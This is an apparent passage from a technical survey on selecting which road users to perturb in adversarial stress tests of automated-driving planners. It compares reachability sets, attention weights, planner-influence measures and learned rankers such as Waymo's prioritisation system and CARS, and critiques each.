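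The 99% figure probably does not apply to real actors. False detections can appear anywhere in the sensors' view, and the ego had to brake, which removes many possible crashes. *SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) also used nuScenes but could discard only 10% of objects. It counted real objects in a box reaching 80 m ahead of the ego, 20 m behind it and 50 m to each side, so distant objects were already excluded.

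Their criteria extend the highway method of Mori and colleagues, which considers more than possible collisions. An object is relevant if it could limit the ego's safe and lawful choices, so a car behind can be relevant because hindering it would be unlawful. In the worst case when following another car, the ego accelerates at 10 m/s² during a 1.5 s reaction time and then brakes at only 7 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 10 m/s². An ego at 15 m/s would then need 98 m to stop, and a car in front at 12 m/s would need 7 m. A car in front at that speed is therefore relevant if it is less than about 91 m ahead, as C is.

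The same assumptions give a distance of about 87 m for a follower like F and about 350 m for an oncoming car like D. This method would therefore keep the three actors that the 3 s rule excluded. In recordings of German motorways, Mori and colleagues found that objects could be relevant up to about 250 m away when the ego was following them and up to 400 m away otherwise, though the recorded stretches were only about 420 m long.

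Storms and colleagues also tested whether the objects they discarded were unimportant by removing them from the recordings and rerunning a program that predicts how vehicles will move. The program's errors did not change measurably. The errors did change when they instead removed every vehicle within 2 m of the ego's line of travel, only 5% of the objects, so the test could detect at least one bad rule for discarding objects. However, the discarded vehicles were driving normally in these recordings, so the result is weak evidence about what they could cause if a tester perturbed them.

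Narrowing the ego's behaviour to a known manoeuvre can rule out more actors. In *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, Topan, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider each possible collision time in turn. They keep only the starting states from which the ego can collide at that time and still have time to complete the manoeuvre, then combine the results. This reduced the safety zone to 30.3% of its original volume for a lane change and 24.0% for a right-angle turn. These are volumes in the space of positions, headings and speeds, so the share of actors ruled out in real traffic could be quite different.

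They tested the smaller zones in 22,944 simulated encounters in which the other vehicle tried to hit the ego. The lane-change zone missed no collisions. The turning zone missed collisions in 0.2% of its trials because the calculation used a coarse grid. They estimated that an extra margin of 1.34 m would have caught them all. A larger problem for a failure search is that the lane-change zone does not cover an ego that abandons its lane change halfway, which may be where the ego's software goes wrong.

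*Set-based prediction* narrows the behaviour of the other traffic instead. It first computes all the space that other cars could occupy, then removes the parts they could reach only by breaking traffic rules (*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2023). Topan and colleagues class work by Althoff and Dolan with methods that assume drivers keep to their lanes, and object that such methods are incomplete because drivers can do other things. The objection is even stronger for a failure search. If the rules forbid B from cutting in and E from stepping into the road, a 3 s horizon keeps only A, and the selection recall falls from 1 to 0.

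### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and simple forward sets

Topan and colleagues computed their zones by *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which can treat the ego and another actor as players in a game. Let z be their joint state and ℓ(z) the distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. Write ℓ* for the smallest value of ℓ that occurs before the horizon ends. The method calculates one of two values for each starting state:

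V(z) = min over the ego's actions, min over the actor's actions, of ℓ*

or

V(z) = max over the ego's actions, min over the actor's actions, of ℓ*.

If both players minimize the value, they both seek a collision, and a negative value means that one is possible. If the ego maximizes it instead, the ego does its best to escape while the actor responds as harmfully as it can, so a negative value means that the actor can force a collision. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the second version to define the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which a disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

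The second version would exclude too many actors. An ego that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 14 m, so neither A nor E can force it to crash. An ego that reacts slowly or wrongly could still hit either of them, and those are the failures the tester wants to find. The best-response game may be more useful after the search, to identify crashes that no ego could have avoided.

Topan and colleagues used two minimums, and the game adds little to that calculation. Each car's motion depends only on its own controls, so a collision is possible exactly when the two occupancies overlap at some moment. A tester could get the same answer by computing exact forward sets for the ego and the actor separately. Over-approximated sets might keep some extra actors but would not exclude one that could collide with the ego.

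Forward sets also need less preparation. The method in *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* took about 3 ms to predict three steps ahead and 10 ms to predict six, including the time to estimate the vehicle's behaviour. It represents the sets as *zonotopes*, symmetrical shapes that a computer can add together with little computation.

The Hamilton-Jacobi method divides the joint state into a grid. Topan and colleagues used five numbers to describe the state of two cars: the other car's relative position in two directions, its relative heading and both speeds. Their grid had 40 × 40 × 20 × 15 × 15 points, or 7.2 million. Solving it took 228 s, after which looking up an object took 4.5 ms. This is fast enough if the tester can reuse the grid for thousands of runs, but the tester has to solve it again whenever the vehicles' limits change.

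A third car adds two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. At the same resolution, this multiplies the grid by 480,000, to about 3.5 trillion points. In their later paper, Topan and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond seven state variables, and three cars need nine. A game in which A brakes while B closes off the left lane is therefore too large for the ordinary grid method. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) reduces the computation without approximating, but only when the system's motion splits into independent parts.

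Computing a reachable set requires limits on how an actor can move but doesn't require lanes, so reachable sets should apply to ships and drones more easily than time-to-collision does. They may not exclude many actors in those settings, however, because drones flying a few metres apart can reach each other within a second or two, and a ship encounter may last long enough for every nearby vessel to arrive.

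## Attention weights as a guide to relevance

Reachability shows which actors could hit the ego, but not that C can affect the ego by making A brake. A neural network trained on recorded traffic might learn such indirect effects. Many networks that predict how road users will move already compute *attention weights*, which control how much information about one actor goes into the network's description of another. Some testers use these weights as relevance scores, assuming that an actor with a large weight has a large influence.

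### How a network computes attention

The network describes each actor by a list of numbers that summarises its position, speed and recent path. It multiplies this list by three learned matrices to get three new lists, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. To update its description of the ego, it takes the dot product of the ego's query q with every other actor's key k, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Actor j then gets the weight

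wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ/√d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. This formula is the *softmax*. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all actors makes the weights add up to one. The network multiplies each actor's value by its weight and adds the results to its description of the ego. Most networks do this several times in parallel, in separate *heads*, and repeat it in successive layers, so each pair of actors has many weights.

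Attention weights depend on what the network has learned, so we can't compute them from the positions and speeds in the six-actor scene. Suppose a network attends only to A, B and E, its keys have four entries (so √d = 2), and the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11. Now add bystanders whose dot products are also 0.

| Actor | Three actors only | Ten bystanders added | Thirty bystanders added |
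|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The bystanders lower every weight but don't change the order of A, B and E. A rule that picks the top two actors therefore still picks A and B, but a rule that picks every actor above 0.1 misses B in the larger crowd. The weights also add up to one even when no actor matters, so three parked cars with equal dot products get a third each. Crowding also affects weights summed over time, because an actor that matters only in crowded moments gets a lower total than one that matters equally on an empty road.

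### ScenGE: choosing vehicles to support an adversary

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025, published in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference) describes a system called ScenGE. A language model first invents one adversary, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. The model draws on a collection of traffic rules, driving-test questions and 14 common crash types, and writes the scene as a program for the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator then adds ten background vehicles and records how they drive.

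ScenGE scores each background vehicle against the trajectories of the ego and the adversary, adds the scores over all frames, and selects the four vehicles with the highest totals. For each one, it finds the frame with the highest score and alters 60% of the trajectory around that frame. One term of the objective brings the vehicle closer to the ego, which can close off an escape route. A second moves it towards the line between the ego and the adversary, where it blocks the view, and a third keeps its motion smooth. This is hard pruning, because the other six vehicles keep their recorded trajectories.

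The printed scoring formula takes dot products of the trajectories themselves, without learned matrices or a softmax, then adds one term that excludes future frames and another that favours recent ones. If the trajectories are plain map coordinates, the ranking depends on the map's origin. One second into our scene, with the origin at the ego's starting point, the ego is at 15 m and D is at 165 m, so D gets the highest dot product (2,475), followed by C, A, E, B and F. If we move the origin 200 m up the road, the order reverses and F comes first. The software probably transforms the coordinates before scoring, because with products in the thousands the term that favours recent frames would hardly matter, yet the collision rate fell from 82.0% to 78.2% when the researchers removed it.

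The ScenGE paper tests its method on three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning, using eight types of traffic situation and 800 generated scenarios per method. It reports that ScenGE produced 31.96% more severe collision cases on average than rival methods. That figure is the percentage-point difference between ScenGE's collision rate of 82.0% and the 50.0% average of five other methods. It measures how often the ego vehicle crashed, not how severely. The best rival, ChatScene, reached 75.1%, which is 6.9 points below ScenGE.

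Even that smaller lead doesn't show that attention picks good vehicles, because ScenGE also differs from competing methods in how it creates the adversary and alters the traffic. The researchers came closest to isolating the choice of vehicles when they varied the number disturbed. Disturbing two, four and six vehicles gave collision rates of 80.3%, 82.0% and 78.1%. They suggest that six vehicles got in each other's way and made the ego drive more cautiously. But the differences are small, and chance alone could produce a gap of almost four points if the 800 scenarios were independent trials. A more useful test would compare disturbing the four highest-scoring vehicles with disturbing four random ones, or the four closest to the ego, but the paper's ablations (tests that remove or replace one component at a time) include neither comparison.

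In a separate test, LMDrive, a driving program built on a language model, had a driving score of 87.7 in harmless scenes, 83.7 with the adversary alone and 80.4 with the altered background vehicles as well. The last two scores have reported margins of about five points each, so the background vehicles' contribution is uncertain. Whether ScenGE chose the right vehicles to alter is a separate question.

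### CCDiff: attention combined with time-to-collision

*Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares its method of choosing actors with alternatives. Its system, CCDiff, generates traffic with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible trajectories remain. During these steps, *guidance* pushes selected actors towards a collision.

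To select which actors to guide, CCDiff computes attention weights between every pair of actors, then sets a weight to zero if the pair's time-to-collision is more than 3 s. Because this masking comes after the softmax, the remaining weights no longer add up to one. CCDiff treats each non-zero weight as a link and looks for *cliques*, groups in which every actor is linked to every other. It ranks actors by how often they occur in cliques and guides only the top k. The appendix gives a slightly different procedure, which builds one clique around each actor and also uses the sum of the attention weights inside it.

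In the six-actor scene, the mask matters more than the attention. If the time-to-collision respects lanes, no pair is within 3 s of colliding and the mask removes every link. If it ignores lanes, three links remain, all involving E:

- E and the ego, 2.7 s apart
- E and B, also 2.7 s apart
- E and A, 10/12 = 0.8 s apart

E therefore ranks first, and A and B tie for second, though attention may break the tie. Guiding two actors would give a selection recall of one half, because either A or B would be left out. Guiding three would raise it to 1. Even a large attention weight could not bring in C, D or F at this point, but CCDiff recalculates the mask as the traffic moves.

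Lin and colleagues replaced this ranking with one based on distance and one made by people, then generated ten seconds of traffic from each of 100 recorded scenes. The table gives the share of scenes with at least one collision.

| Actors guided | CCDiff's ranking | Distance ranking | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
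| 4 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

CCDiff's ranking led with two or more actors. At five actors, it led ranking by distance by nine scenes in a hundred. With independent samples of this size, chance could produce a gap of 13 or 14. The methods used the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison might be more precise, but Lin and colleagues do not report one.

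In the bottom row of the table, the system guides every actor, so the ranking should no longer affect who receives guidance. But CCDiff's version still led the distance version by 0.15. Some other difference between the versions must have contributed, or the results vary a lot from run to run. Either explanation weakens the case that better selection caused the lead at five actors.

The collision rate also counts crashes between any two actors, even if the ego drives on undisturbed, and the experiment had no separate system under test. CCDiff had other aims besides causing the most collisions. With five guided actors, STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues' system, produced collisions in 53% of scenes, compared with CCDiff's 46%, but its traffic left the road more often (7.5% against 1.0%).

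Lin and colleagues did not test attention without the mask. Across the 100 scenes, the number of cliques in the time-to-collision graph had a correlation of 0.49 with collisions, compared with 0.01 for a graph based on distance. This suggests that time-to-collision was useful, but it is not evidence that the attention weights added anything to it. In one of their examples, a chain-reaction crash, the distance graph missed the indirect link between a turning car and the cars queuing farther back. C has a similar indirect link to the ego, but CCDiff's mask removes it.

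### Does a large weight mean a large influence?

A large attention weight is easy to read as evidence of influence. *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024), for example, describes a case where a prediction network gives a pedestrian the highest attention score, and takes this to indicate that the prediction accounted for the pedestrian.

Attention weights alone can be a misleading guide to relevance, because an actor contributes its weight times its value vector. If A, B and E have the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example, but their value vectors have lengths 0.2, 1 and 4, their contributions have lengths 0.13, 0.24 and 0.36, which reverses the order. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for the length of these vectors among several proposed repairs to raw attention. Even a long contribution may have little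 effect if later layers ignore it.

Language researchers have argued about the same inference since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that the weights a model gives to words often do not correlate with gradient-based importance, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. They argued that if several sets of weights fit the same prediction, none of them can reliably explain why the model made it.

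Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text without retraining the network that produces them. When a classifier reduces 179 words, the average length in one collection of film reviews, to a yes-or-no answer, many different weights can produce the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist.

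"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. The simplest sets all the weights equal and checks whether the model gets worse. On a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, dropped only from 0.942 to 0.934. The model hardly needed attention for this task, so its weights could explain little. A second test retrains the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance.

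The third test imposes one model's attention weights on a simpler network that looks at each word separately. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes, the original model's weights gave an F1 score of 0.753, compared with 0.404 for equal weights. The fourth test trains a new model to make the same predictions with different attention. Such models exist, but when Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed these models' weights on the simple network, the diabetes score was only 0.503, so the original weights contained useful information about the words that the alternatives lacked.

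Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its output. A failure search needs something close to a faithful explanation, because a convincing attention map is useless if disturbing the car it highlights changes nothing. They also accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence that attention did not correlate strongly with the effect of leaving a word out. That evidence matters most here because choosing an actor to disturb is a similar problem. The existence of alternative weights that give the same prediction matters less, since a tester can use any set that picks the right actors.

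Later language studies give mixed results. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words to see how soon a model's decision changed, and found that combining attention with its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an overview in which the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed, so attention did not separate failures from successes.

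### Tests on traffic models

Unlike a text model, a network that predicts traffic motion has to learn how vehicles affect one another. Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*, tested whether such a network's attention reflects those effects. They scored each actor by the length of the vector it contributes to the ego's description, which avoids the problem with raw weights. They removed actors from 2,000 recorded driving samples and measured how far the ego's predicted path moved.

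The correlation between the score and the change was 0.477 for the highest-scoring actor, 0.341 for the second and 0.211 for the third. The relationship is real but loose, as the top actor's score accounts for 13% or 26% of the variation in how far the path moved, depending on which of the paper's two analyses one uses. In most samples, removing that actor hardly turned the path, with a median change in direction of 0.002 radians, or about a tenth of a degree.

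These correlations compare actors of the same rank across scenes, so they show that a top actor with a high score tends to matter more than a top actor with a low score in another scene. A tester needs to know whether the first actor in a scene matters more than the second, and Hazard and colleagues do not report how often it did. The weaker correlation at lower ranks does not show that lower-ranked actors matter less, because a correlation measures how closely scores and effects vary together, not how large the effects are.

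The choice of layer may also affect the selection. The network had two attention layers, and in the median sample at least one actor's normalised score differed by 0.37 between them. However, correlations were similar overall using the last layer (0.512), the average of the two layers (0.498) or their maximum (0.524).

Attention may partly reproduce simpler scores. Hazard and colleagues found most attention on actors directly in front of the ego and very little on those behind. *ProphNet* (2023) shows a similar pattern, with more attention on vehicles in front and to the side, and the network in *AgentFormer* (2021) gives nearby actors more attention than distant ones. In our scene, such a network would probably give more attention to A than to F, although F is closer. Choosing actors by attention would then avoid some of the rear-end crashes that choosing by distance encourages, but a tester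 could get much of that benefit by ranking actors by distance and leaving out those behind. To show that attention adds anything, an experiment would have to compare it with that rule.

All these networks process ordinary driving, so in an undisturbed scene their weights have the same weakness as time-to-collision. B may get little weight until something makes it move over. Recomputing the weights during the search would not help before then.

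### Attention inside the tested system

CCDiff takes its attention weights from the network that generates the traffic, and Hazard and colleagues take theirs from a predictor that stands in for the ego's planner. Both are indirect evidence about the tested system, which may react to different actors. If the tested system contains an attention network and the tester can access its internals, the tester could use that network's weights instead.

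*PlanT* (2022) examines a planner that chooses a path from a list of nearby objects. The researchers added up the attention on each vehicle over all layers and heads. They then let a separate expert driving program check for collisions only with the vehicle that had the highest total. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score. The weights also identified the relevant vehicle in a scene where ranking by distance would have failed, because two closer vehicles were moving away at high speed.

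The result shows that one well-chosen vehicle is usually enough for driving safely in ordinary simulated traffic. It is weaker evidence about failures, especially those that need two disturbed actors. The test also measured the expert's driving, not PlanT's response to each vehicle. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), on the successor PlanT 2.0, makes a related distinction, treating an attention weight as a measure of how strongly information from an object flows into the output rather than of the object's causal impact.

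Relying on the tested planner's own attention can also hide its mistakes. If the planner overlooks E, E will probably have a low weight, and a tester who disturbs only the actors with high weights would miss the mistake. PlanT sometimes gave the highest weight to a very close vehicle behind the ego and missed the relevant one. In our scene, the equivalent error would lead a tester to disturb F when the planner's weakness concerned A or E.

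A tester could instead disturb actors that are dangerous by reachability or time-to-collision but get little weight from the planner. Some of those low weights will be correct, so the tester would have to compare this method with random selection to see whether the mismatch helps find real mistakes. The method would also require access to the planner's internals, which adaptive stress testing does not otherwise need.

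## Measured and learned influence on the tested system

A tester can also find out which actors matter without looking inside the tested system, by changing the scene and comparing how the system responds. For an automated car, the tester runs the *planner*, the software that chooses the car's path, with and without an actor and measures how much the planned path changes. Repeated runs take time, so some developers train a model on the results and use it to rank the actors instead.

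### Adding and removing actors

Let f(S) be the plan when the scene contains only the actors in S, N the set of all actors, and d a distance between two plans, such as the average gap between matching points. The tester can add actor i to an empty scene or remove it from the full one:

influence by addition = d(f({i}), f(∅))

influence by removal = d(f(N), f(N without i))

*Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that adds an actor. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) uses the version that removes one. It compares the paths the ego actually takes and also applies the definition to groups of actors.

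Adding agents and removing them can give opposite results. For example, a planner might hold 15 m/s but slow to 12 m/s if there is a slower car within 80 m in its lane, or if a car on one side of its path and a pedestrian on the other leave it no room to swerve. If the ego changes speed instantly, the two plans are 3, 6 and 9 m apart after one, two and three seconds, an average of 6 m. The table shows what happens when the scene contains only A and C, or only B and E.

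| Pair | Speed with neither | Speed with either one | Speed with both | Influence of each by addition | Influence of each by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 15 m/s | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 6 m | 0 |
| B and E | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 12 m/s | 0 | 6 m |

A and C are redundant because either is enough to slow the ego, so removing only one changes nothing. B and E each look irrelevant alone because the ego slows only when both are present.

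In the full six-actor scene, removal scores every actor at zero because something else always makes the ego slow down. Addition scores A and C at 6 m each and the others at zero. A tester who disturbed only A and C would miss both known failures from the earlier example, since one needs A and B and the other needs E.

The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, is a compromise that averages the change an actor makes over every order in which the actors could enter the scene. Here it gives A and C 2.5 m each, B and E 0.5 m each, and D and F nothing. The top four actors would include everyone needed for both failures, but the top two would still be A and C. Computing the value exactly takes a planner run for every possible subset of actors.

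| Test | Planner runs for n actors | Six actors | Thirty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each actor to an empty scene | n + 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Remove each actor from the full scene | n + 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Remove each actor and each pair | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 22 | 466 |
| Try every subset | 2ⁿ | 64 | About 1.1 billion |

These counts are for a single moment. A search already runs the planner on the full scene, so removing one actor at a time adds n runs per step. Rescoring six actors at each of 50 steps in 1,000 simulations would add 300,000 planner runs. If A and C were the only actors in the scene, also removing them as a pair would show that they are redundant. With all six actors present, every pair would still score zero, because B and E keep the ego slow after A and C are removed. The tester would have to remove three actors, A, C and either B or E, to change the plan.

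Rahimi and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians. The ego often changed its path when they removed more than two neighbours who had individually shown almost no influence.

### Noise, indirect effects and disturbed behaviour

Some planners give a different answer each time they run, which makes small influences hard to measure. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia model that turns camera images into a path, on 210 street scenes. The study used an image generator to replace one object at a time with plausible background, and repeated the test with three random seeds. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. A random ranking would give about 20%, since scenes averaged about 15 objects, so the rankings were better than chance, but a single run would still be a poor basis for choosing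 which objects to perturb.

Part of this instability may come from the set-up, since the model received only one still image from the front camera. The editing may also have affected the ranking, because replacing a larger object changes more of the image, and the top-ranked object covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for the second. A simulator can delete an actor cleanly, without image editing. A tester can also rerun the unchanged scene with several seeds to measure how far the plan moves by chance, then ignore any influence smaller than that.

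A tester also needs to know what counts as a large influence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares the effect of removing an object with that of blanking the camera, which gives each driving model its own scale. Even a large change may be harmless. Among the most influential quarter of objects in Panda and colleagues' test, the size of the change was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with whether the model's best path moved closer to or farther from the human driver's.

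Rahimi and colleagues call an influence indirect when the ego never sees the actor responsible for it. Removing that actor reveals the influence only if the other actors can react. If the tester removes C but replays A's recorded motion, A still drives at 12 m/s and C seems to have no effect through A. If A can react, it may speed up once C has gone, and the ego can then speed up too. Human labellers tend to miss indirect influences. AutoBots, a network that predicts how people will move, underestimated most influences, especially indirect ones. A tester who saves time by replacing the real planner with a prediction network may therefore overlook actors like C.

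*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) reverses the test by removing the ego and measuring how another actor's predicted behaviour changes. This finds the actors that respond to the ego, which may not be the ones the ego responds to.

A more basic limitation of removing actors is that a failure search disturbs them instead. Removing B shows whether its presence matters, but not what happens when it moves into the ego's lane. A test closer to the search would disturb one actor at a time and measure how near the ego comes to a collision. With the four changes of movement assumed earlier, testing six actors at a single moment takes 24 simulations, plus one with no disturbance. Testing every combination of changes by two actors adds 15 × 16 = 240 simulations. The tester is then already running a small failure search, and could still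 miss a failure that depends on a disturbance at another time.

### Waymo's prioritisation system

Refaat and colleagues' system, developed at the automated-driving company Waymo, learns to predict influence from a planner's past decisions. An automated car can't run its slowest and most accurate prediction models on every road user in real time, so the system ranks road users by importance before each planning cycle. It uses those models for the most important ones and faster, possibly less accurate processing for the rest.

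To produce training labels, the researchers ran their planner in simulation on recorded drives. The planner searches for a low-cost path that satisfies constraints imposed by other actors, such as keeping clear of a particular car. It adjusts the path step by step and tracks which constraints restrict it. The researchers recorded how much each actor's constraint changed the plan and used thresholds to class the actor as most relevant, relevant or less relevant. They kept the classes coarse because a change of speed is hard to compare with a change of route.

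This method labels every actor in one planner run, but it needs access to the planner's internals. It may also have trouble with redundant actors, since C may get no credit if slowing for A already satisfies C's constraint. Refaat and colleagues suggest adding actors to an empty scene as an alternative for black-box planners, but they did not use it in their experiments.

The ranking model starts with a *convolutional network*, which scans images with small learned filters. Its input is ten top-down pictures showing the lanes and the positions, speeds, accelerations and headings of the ego and other actors. Two of the pictures store the times at which the ego and the others were, or should be, at each point, so the network can capture movement without processing video frames. The network produces a map of importance scores, which goes into *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a series of trees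 in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees also use hand-designed features, such as an actor's distance from the ego's planned path and the time until it could collide with the ego.

The pictures cover an 80 m by 80 m square centred on the ego, so the network's view extends only 40 m ahead. In the six-actor scene, A, B and F are inside the square, E is on its edge, and C and D are outside. The trees can still rank C and D, but only from the hand-designed features.

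Refaat and colleagues trained both parts on pairs of actors from the same moment. If actor i has a higher label than actor j and the model gives them scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the penalty is

log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

If actor A should rank above actor F, the penalty is 0.13 when their scores are 2 and 0, and 2.13 when the scores are swapped. This *pairwise loss* trains the model to put actors in the right order, while a *pointwise loss* trains it to classify each actor separately.

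The researchers trained the system on about 54 million planning cycles and tested it on about 11 million others. The table shows how often each method put one of the most relevant actors first.

| Ranking method | A most relevant actor came first |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, mainly favouring whoever will reach the ego's path soonest | 21.89% |
| Boosted trees with hand-designed features, pointwise loss | 35.64% |
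| Boosted trees with hand-designed features, pairwise loss | 77.97% |
| Boosted trees with the network's scores added, pairwise loss | 86.88% |

Changing the loss improved the result by 42 percentage points, and adding the network improved it by another 9. The rules' poor result is further evidence against ranking by arrival time alone. However, all four figures measure agreement with one company's planner, and another planner might react to different actors.

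### Using such a ranking to find failures

The most serious problem for a failure search is that the labels record what the planner reacted to, whether or not the reaction was correct. Relying on the planner's attention has the same weakness, but here the weakness is built into the training data. If the planner wrongly ignores E, the model learns to rank similar pedestrians low in other scenes too.

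An actor that Waymo's car ranks too low still gets basic processing, but in a search with hard pruning, one such mistake can make a failure impossible to find.

Refaat and colleagues' other measure of success suits their use of the ranking, which tolerates more error. The measure gives an actor in fourth place half the credit it would earn in first place, and one in sixteenth place a quarter. But a rule that disturbs only the top two actors misses a needed actor whether it ranks fourth or sixteenth. A tester using such a rule would do better to count how often the selection includes every actor needed to produce the failure.

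Speed matters less offline. Waymo's trees rank thousands of actors in about 0.5 ms, and the network takes about 10 ms. Testers who choose actors once per scene probably have time to run the planner for each actor, but those who reselect at every step may need a learned approximation.

### CARS: predicting the adversary

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, published in May 2026, introduces CARS, a system that trains a classifier specifically to choose adversaries. The classifier's 13 features, which include closing speeds and the change in distance over the last five steps, contain no direct information about what the ego's planner would do if the vehicle were absent. CARS therefore predicts which vehicle is likely to conflict with the ego and does not measure influence.

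The classifier uses boosted trees and runs ten times a second. A new vehicle must rank first five times in a row, so a switch takes about half a second to confirm. Between 12% and 16% of simulated runs needed a switch.

This low switching rate does not show that the original choice was right in the other runs. Once CARS selects a vehicle, it steers that vehicle towards the ego, which tends to raise the vehicle's score, while the remaining traffic keeps its usual behaviour. Another vehicle, such as B, could therefore outrank A only if it drifted towards the ego without being steered. In the smooth lane change calculated earlier, B would move only about 12 cm in the first second and touch the ego after 2.8 s, so the classifier would have little time to detect the movement and confirm the switch.

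On validation data, the classifier ranked the labelled adversary in its top three for 97.8% of 135 ego-adversary pairs from 62 scenes. If the 2,131 vehicle samples were spread evenly over those pairs, each pair had about 16 candidates, and a random top three would have contained the adversary 19% of the time. The classifier clearly learned to recognise the labelled adversaries. But CARS disturbs only the highest-ranked vehicle, and the labelled adversary ranked first in 83.0% of pairs.

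The researchers designed CARS to find crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. To test this, they replayed each crash with a model of such a driver controlling the ego's speed. The model avoided 88.7% of CARS's crashes, compared with 44.8% of the best rival method's. Better selection may not explain the difference, because CARS's share fell to 45.2%, about the same as the best rival's, when the researchers simplified the model that generates the adversary's movements.

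### Why finding the label is different from finding the failure

The 97.8% figure measures recall against labels, while selection recall measures whether the rule picks every actor in a minimal failure set. Each of the 135 pairs has one labelled adversary. If a failure needs both actors A and B but only A is labelled, the classifier gets full credit for finding A even if it ranks B last.

The difference can be large. Suppose 60% of known failures need only the labelled adversary, and the other 40% also need a second vehicle, which ranks in the top three half the time. If the two chances are independent, the selection recall of the top three is 0.978 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.78. A rule that disturbs one actor at a time would miss any failure that requires disturbing both together. The CARS paper lists such coordinated attacks as a limitation. It also tested only vehicles, so its results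 are not evidence about pedestrians like E.

A classifier trained on labels can also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. The paper doesn't explain how its adversaries were labelled, but testers would naturally take labels from near-misses or crashes found by an earlier search. If that search disturbed only the closest vehicle, every labelled adversary would be a close vehicle, and the training data would contain no example of a car like C causing a crash by making A brake. The classifier would learn to prefer close vehicles, and it would still score well on validation data from the same source.

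Human labels don't solve this problem, because people miss indirect effects and a planner may react to actors that people consider irrelevant. Labels from the removal test avoid human judgement but miss redundant actors. More data of the same kind would reduce random errors in either set of labels, but it wouldn't reveal the influences that the labels miss. If a language model writes the selection function, the tester doesn't need training labels but still has to check the function against failures.

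### When the whole team is under test

A drone swarm or a team of robots may have no single ego. All its members belong to the tested system, and the tester disturbs some of them to see whether the team fails. Influence then means the effect on a joint outcome, such as the team's total reward. For a set K of disturbed members, it is

influence of K = normal team reward − lowest team reward that the members of K can cause.

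In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) try to find the most influential set of agents of a given size. A team of 1,000 agents has more than 10¹³⁹ possible sets of 100, and the tester must also find the most harmful behaviour for each set. Earlier methods for small teams ranked agents by their contribution to the reward, tried random sets, or used evolutionary search to improve a set.

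Li and colleagues make the problem manageable by separating the choice of members from the search for harmful behaviour. They train a model on the team's ordinary behaviour to estimate how much reward the team would lose in the worst case. In two simulated tasks, its estimates correlated at 0.97 and 0.91 with the results of training the disturbed members to do harm. The tester can then choose members without repeating that training for every candidate set.

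They tried two selection methods. The *greedy* method adds one member at a time, choosing whichever causes the largest further loss. The other uses reinforcement learning to plan the whole set. Greedy selection is risky when members matter only in combination. In the earlier example, adding B or E first would bring no gain, even though the pair changes the ego's plan.

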